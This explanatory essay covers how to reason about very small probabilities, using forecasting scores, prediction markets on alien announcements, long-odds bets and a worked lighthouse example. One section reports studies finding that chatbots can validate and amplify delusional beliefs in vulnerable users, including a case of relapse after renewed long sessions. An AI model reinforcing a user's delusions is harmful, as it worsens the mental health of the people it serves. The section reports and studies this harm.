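Regulators did not treat the memo as conclusive. Makary said in December 2025 that the FDA would not add its most prominent warning to the vaccines, according to California Insider's *FDA Not Adding 'Black Box' Warning to COVID-19 Vaccines*. In June 2026 the CDC reportedly awarded Pfizer contracts for Covid vaccines worth about $1.24 billion, and in August the FDA approved updated versions, according to ABC News' *FDA approves updated COVID vaccines* (2026). Prasad had left the agency by then.

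In November Johnson released a second FDA review, of 88 reported deaths among young adults. Raflik (2026), in *Chairman Johnson Releases Internal FDA Memo on COVID-19 Vaccine Deaths*, says the reviewers rated three as possibly related to the vaccine. All three were women, aged 19, 20 and 21, who developed myocarditis after a second dose. Their ages and the second dose fit the known pattern, but the condition mostly affects young men. If one case in five is a woman, and women with it are no more likely to die than men, the chance that all three deaths would be women is 1 in 125. Either at least one of these deaths probably had another cause, or the condition is more dangerous for women than doctors had thought.

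### Psychosis in chatbot users

Since 2025, doctors and journalists have described people who became psychotic during long conversations with AI chatbots. About 27 people in 100,000 develop a psychotic disorder for the first time each year, according to a 2019 meta-analysis by Hannah Jongsma and colleagues. At that rate, a billion users would have about 270,000 new cases a year, or 5,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect, so thousands of stories would not show that chatbots cause psychosis. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is hundreds of thousands of people, but it is below the roughly 0.4% of the population who have a psychotic disorder at any time. The evidence for more than coincidence is about how chatbots affect delusions. *Delusions by Design?* (2025), by Hamilton Morrin and colleagues, reviewed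 more than a dozen reported cases and argued that chatbots can validate and amplify delusional beliefs, particularly in people who are already vulnerable. Danish psychiatrists who searched the records of almost 54,000 patients reported 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have harmed them, most commonly by reinforcing delusions. In the most informative case, Joseph Pierre and colleagues in California described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She recovered in hospital and relapsed after going back to long chatbot sessions. This is recurrence on re-exposure, but she had also been short of sleep and taking stimulants, either of which can bring on psychosis. None of these studies compared new cases among heavy users with new cases among similar people who rarely use chatbots, which researchers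 would need to do to measure any excess.

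## How do forecasters handle probabilities below one percent?

Researchers can check a suspicion about a drug by running a larger study. It is much harder to check whether a strange claim deserved a probability of 1% or 0.1%, because the claim will probably turn out false either way. Forecasters deal with this by scoring themselves over many questions, but they need a great many questions when the probabilities are small.

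### Keeping score

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to whatever happened. Someone who gave an event a 1% chance scores ln 0.01, or −4.6, if it occurs and ln 0.99, or −0.010, if it doesn't. Scores closer to zero are better.

Suppose Anna gives every event on a list a 1% chance and Ben gives each one 0.1%, and both are scored by the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Anna loses about 0.009 points relative to Ben each time an event fails to occur. She gains about 2.3, the logarithm of 10, each time one occurs, because she gave it ten times his probability. The difference between their total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts, so a lead of 3.0 means that the results are about 20 times as likely under the leader's forecasts as under the other's.

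| True frequency of the events | Average lead per question | Questions needed for a lead of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Anna, by 0.0141 | about 213 |
| 0.1% | Ben, by 0.0067 | about 445 |

These are averages, and actual results depend a lot on luck. Even if Anna is exactly right, there is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 events occurs, which would leave Ben ahead.

Forecasters cannot check smaller probabilities this way. To favour 1 in 1,000,000 over 1 in 100,000 by the same factor, a forecaster would need about 330,000 questions without a single event, which would take 900 years at one question a day. A forecasting record therefore cannot show which of the two figures was right for the lighthouse claim.

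Many forecasters instead use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. It hardly separates Anna from Ben, since her score is only 0.018 better than his when an event occurs. Someone who says 0% and is wrong loses 1 point under the Brier score but infinitely many under the logarithmic score, which therefore enforces Cromwell's rule.

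### Doubt about one's own reasoning

When there is no track record to go by, people rely on arguments, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagined a scientific report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

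P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would mean a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the second half of the formula comes to one in a million. The true risk is then about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

"Probing the Improbable" describes 1 in 1,000 as an optimistic estimate of the chance that a scientific argument is seriously flawed. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though they have every reason to be careful. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because a contractor's software used imperial units where NASA's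 expected metric ones.

One test case was the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. The usual reassurance was that cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. In *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010), the blogger Scott Alexander noted that people had used this argument to put the risk as low as 1 in 10²⁵. But the physicists Giddings and Mangano pointed out that a black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made in the collider might not. They then used white dwarf stars to reach the same reassuring conclusion.

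The conclusion was right, but the first argument could not support a figure like 1 in 10²⁵. As Alexander says, someone who is 99% sure that an argument is sound can use it to lower a probability by a factor of a hundred at most. A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reason as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million.

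This is one way to set the prior for the lighthouse. An engineer might calculate that a lamp without power has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of glowing. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her physics leaves out something relevant, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the lamp would glow in that case, the overall probability is about one in a million, however small her first figure was.

### When the floor adds up to nonsense

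Eliezer Yudkowsky came close to a general rule that no claim, however strange, should get less than some minimum probability. In *When not to use probabilities*, he doubted that he could make a million statements as authoritative as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once.

A fixed minimum probability produces absurd totals when applied to many cases. Suppose a lottery sells 100 million tickets at £2 each and has one prize of £10 million. A forecaster who never assigns a probability below one in a million would value each ticket at £10 and buy as many as possible. They would also have to expect 100 winning tickets. Similarly, an engineer who assigns a one-in-a-million chance that any given unplugged appliance is running should expect about ten out of 10 million to be running.

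*Advancing Certainty*, by the LessWrong user komponisto, argues that doubt about a model needs reasons just as the model does. Lord Kelvin wrongly calculated that evolution by natural selection was impossible. Komponisto says scientists should find Kelvin's mistake and avoid repeating it, after which his failure is a weaker reason to doubt today's calculations. This is fair for known mistakes, but it doesn't help with mistakes that nobody has noticed.

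Alexander's essay has the better answer, which is that doubting an argument returns a person to what they would have believed without it, and that may already be a tiny probability. Someone who doesn't know how the lottery works would still give a particular ticket one chance in 100 million, because a rigged draw is no more likely to favour that ticket than any other. For the lamp, the figure to examine is the engineer's second 1 in 1,000. If physics does leave something out, the effect could turn up in kettles, clocks, distant stars or nowhere that anyone would notice, and the probability has to be divided among all of these. One in a million is therefore high for a lamp picked at random. It is easier to defend if something set this lamp apart before the reports began.

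Thorstad makes a similar point about predictions in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He objects to people who defend a poorly supported claim about humanity's far future by saying that even a 1% chance would matter, given the stakes. As a counterexample, he describes a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such predictions, and since rival ones can't all come true, most must have tiny probabilities. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of his targets, replied that he had used 1% only to illustrate how expected value works, and that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the claim he was discussing. That may well be so, but he is then arguing about how plausible the two claims are, which is what Thorstad was asking for.

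### The rock that is almost always right

Alexander later described the opposite habit in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work*. A security guard at a pillow shop sometimes hears a noise, and it is always the wind. He stops checking and is right 99.9% of the time, but a rock with "there are no robbers" written on it would do the job equally well. Alexander describes the same habit in a doctor who reassures every patient, and in a sceptic who used to research strange claims before debunking them and now skips the research.

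The guard would say "it's the wind" whether or not there was a robber in the stockroom, so his answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. Anyone who already knows robberies are rare learns nothing from him. Ten such guards provide no more evidence than one, but a listener who thinks each of them went to look might become far too confident that there is no robber.

In another of Alexander's stories, a queen rules an island whose volcano has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest vulcanologist sees warning signs before 80% of eruptions and in 2% of quiet years. If she gives a warning whenever she sees them, she is right in 98% of years, while a rock that always predicts no eruption is right in 99.9%. If the queen judges them only by how often they are right, she will dismiss the vulcanologist and keep the rock.

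The logarithmic score is fairer. The vulcanologist should say about 4% after seeing the signs and about 0.02% otherwise. Over 500 quiet years, her total would be almost the same as that of someone who said 0.1% every year. If an eruption followed her warning, she would score about 3.7 higher than that person.

Zvi Mowshowitz defended the rock in *Rock is Strong*, his reply to Alexander. The case for the rock depends on how much harm false alarms do. About 25 of every 26 warnings from the vulcanologist would be false, so the queen should evacuate the island only if an eruption would do more than 26 times as much harm as an evacuation, which is easy to believe of a volcano. But if the guard hears 1,000 noises for every robbery, and each check costs £2 of his time, the shop should buy the rock, because he spends £2,000 to catch a thief who might have taken £500 worth of pillows.

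Physicists can sensibly ignore most designs for perpetual motion machines, because examining them all would leave no time for physics. But it is a mistake to count the unexamined designs as failures and then cite that record as evidence against the next design.

### What a market price measures

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens, so a price of 7¢ suggests a probability of about 7%. *Strangest Prediction Markets in 2026* (Humphries, 2026) reports that contracts on aliens drew more money this year after President Trump ordered the release of the government's UFO files. By June, nearly 19,000 people had traded about $27 million on one of these contracts (Struct, *Will the US confirm that aliens exist before 2027?*).

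That contract, on the exchange Polymarket, pays out if the president, a cabinet member, one of the Joint Chiefs of Staff or any federal agency "definitively states that extraterrestrial life or technology exists" by the end of 2026. Orrery's *Will the US confirm that aliens exist before 2027?* recorded a price of 18¢ on 6 May, two days before the first files came out. In early October, the price was 7¢ on *US Confirms That Aliens Exist?*, the page for the same question on Polymarket's American exchange. A similar contract with a deadline of 30 June had already settled as No.

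The shorter time left in the year explains the drop from 18¢ to 7¢. An 18% chance over the 239 days from 6 May to the end of the year is about 0.083% a day. At the same daily rate, the chance over the 88 days left in early October would be 7%. Traders apparently thought an announcement was just as likely on any given day after several batches of files as before the first.

Solflare's *Will the U.S. confirm that aliens exist?* reports that contract prices in mid-May implied a 29% chance of an announcement before 2028 and a 36% chance before 20 January 2029, when the next president takes office. Because the contracts are about an announcement, the 36% should not be read as the chance that alien craft visit the Earth.

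The contract depends on an announcement. It would pay out if NASA found microbes on Mars and said so without hedging. It might also pay out if a cabinet secretary made a definite statement that was wrong. It would not pay out if craft were visiting and every official kept quiet. A trader who saw a 3% chance of a careless statement, a 1% chance of microbes and a 0.01% chance of confirmed visitors would pay about 4¢, and almost none of that price would reflect the chance of visitors.

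Tying up traders' money until a contract settles also raises the price of unlikely events. Suppose everyone knows a contract will settle as No in a year, and savings accounts pay 4%. Nobody will pay more than about 96¢ for the No side, because 96¢ in the bank would also grow to $1. The Yes side can therefore trade at 4¢ even if the event is impossible, unless the exchange pays interest on the money. At the same 4% rate, lost interest could account for about 10¢ of the 36¢ contract, but only 1¢ of the 7¢ in October. Someone certain of No in October could have paid 94¢ and earned more than 6% in under three months. The rest of the price probably reflects some real expectation that an official would say something.

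Bettors also tend to overpay for unlikely outcomes, which economists call the longshot bias. In American horse racing, Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers found that bets at 100 to 1 or longer lost about 61% of the money staked, while bets on favourites lost about 5.5%. People who enjoy betting on aliens may push up the price in the same way, and the traders who could correct it have to lock up 94¢ to earn 6¢. Prices of a few cents are therefore the least reliable on the exchange.

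### Bets at long odds

Private bets allow for smaller probabilities. In 2023 an anonymous user of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning, offered people money up front in return for a promise to pay back far more if UFOs turned out within five years to have an explanation beyond known science. The bettor would win if the forum's users came to think this more likely than not. Several people accepted at 50 to 1, and Yudkowsky staked $150,000 against $1,000.

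At those odds, Yudkowsky breaks even if he has a 1 in 150 chance of having to pay, or about 0.67%. Accepting the bet therefore suggests he thought the chance was lower. It doesn't show how much lower, and he said $150,000 was as much as he cared to stake at his current level of wealth. The bettor must have thought the chance was higher than 0.67%, by enough to cover the risk that people would not pay.

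*Yet more ufo betting put up or shut up* describes a second offer on LessWrong, this time over three years. The new bettor wanted odds of 150 to 1, or 100 to 1 from people who could document their assets, or 75 to 1 from people who put the money in escrow. One reply called locking up $75,000 for three years to gain $1,000 a terrible deal even for someone 99.9% sure of winning. The same money would earn about $9,400 at 4% interest, so even someone certain that UFOs had ordinary causes would refuse. The bettor suspected that users had become more afraid to bet since July, but refusing these terms is little evidence of that.

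Another reply suggested that each side stake only $1,000 and let a random number decide whether the winner collects. The believer, if right, collects with a probability of 99.33%, while the sceptic, if right, collects with a probability of 0.66%. This keeps the odds at about 150 to 1 without either side having to risk or lock up a large sum.

Some bets show very little about what the two sides believe. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, has bet Avi Loeb $1,000 that nobody will have confirmed alien visitors by the end of 2030. Loeb wins if at least two of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the American Astronomical Society affirm the discovery of alien technology or life on Earth, or of an alien-made interstellar object. *Skeptic* notes that the stakes go to the Galileo Project Foundation whoever wins. Loeb directs the Galileo Project, so he could think his chances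 were one in a million and still be glad to take part. IBTimes UK's *Sceptic Michael Shermer Reportedly Bets That 'Extraterrestrials Will Not Be Confirmed'* (2026) reported in October that the bet stood. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* compares bets on Long Bets, which hosts the wager, with the return on an ordinary stock index and concludes that the programme is a poor way to raise money even for charity.

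A bet also depends on the people involved. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace won £500 from a man who believed that the Earth was flat, but according to Skeptic he had to go to court to collect it. The economist Bryan Caplan bet against Robin Hanson's view of UFOs, and Caplan himself decides whether the evidence has convinced him. In Econlib's *alien bet* (2021), Caplan explains that the two are best friends and Hanson trusts him. He did say in advance what would be enough, such as long, high-quality video of aliens or their technology, confirmed by several respected news organisations.

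### One update, written down

A forecaster who can't test a small probability against a scoresheet or a market can still record how she reached it, so that others can check each step. Suppose the harbour office asks a forecaster to assess the lighthouse claim after a year in which 20 people report seeing the lamp lit. Before she opens the file, she writes down everything except the number of reports.

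| Entry | What she records |
|---|---|
| Claim | the lamp lit itself this year with no source of power |
| Prior range | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000, with 1 in 1,000,000 in the middle |
| Background rate | an average of 5, 10 or 20 mistaken reports a year, each equally likely |
| Effect if the claim is true | 10 more reports a year |
| Shared error | a prankster with a lantern (prior 1%), who would also add 10 a year |
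| Evidence | 20 reports |
| Likelihood ratio against separate mistakes | 1.6 |
| Resulting range | 1 in 6.3 million to 1 in 63,000, with 1 in 630,000 in the middle |
| Prankster | rises from 1% to 1.6% |

The likelihood ratio comes from the Poisson formula, which gives the chance of exactly n independent events in a year when the average is m:

mⁿ × e⁻ᵐ/n!

If mistakes average 5, 10 or 20 a year, the chance of exactly 20 reports in a year is almost zero, 0.19% or 8.9%, which averages 3.0%. If the lamp adds ten reports a year, the chances become 4.2%, 8.9% and 1.3%, which average 4.8%. The 20 reports are therefore about 1.6 times as likely if the lamp has this effect. If she had known that mistakes averaged exactly 10 a year, the ratio would have been about 48, so not knowing the background rate makes the reports much weaker evidence. The reports are also just as likely if a prankster is responsible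 as if the claim is true, so the prankster remains about 10,000 times more probable.

Her last entry is an observation that would make the claim about ten times as probable. In the original test, an engineer removes the lamp on random nights. In this variant, which starts in January, the clerk will toss a coin every afternoon, keep the result sealed, and on tails swap the lamp for an identical one from the stores. If the claim is false, reports should be equally common with either lamp. If the claim is true, the real lamp causes about half the reports in a normal year, so reports should be twice as common on its nights as on the substitute's. Each report from a night with the real lamp then has a likelihood ratio of 2/3 over 1/2, or 4/3. If the real lamp is in place on all of the next eight nights with reports, the combined ratio is (4/3)⁸, which is almost exactly 10, and the middle of her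 range will move to about 1 in 63,000.

She expects this to happen about 1 time in 256. It has to be rare, because a forecaster who saw more than a 1 in 10 chance of evidence that would raise a claim's probability tenfold should already have given the claim a higher probability. If the eight nights instead split evenly between the two lamps, the ratio will be 0.62, and the claim's probability will return to about 1 in 1,000,000.
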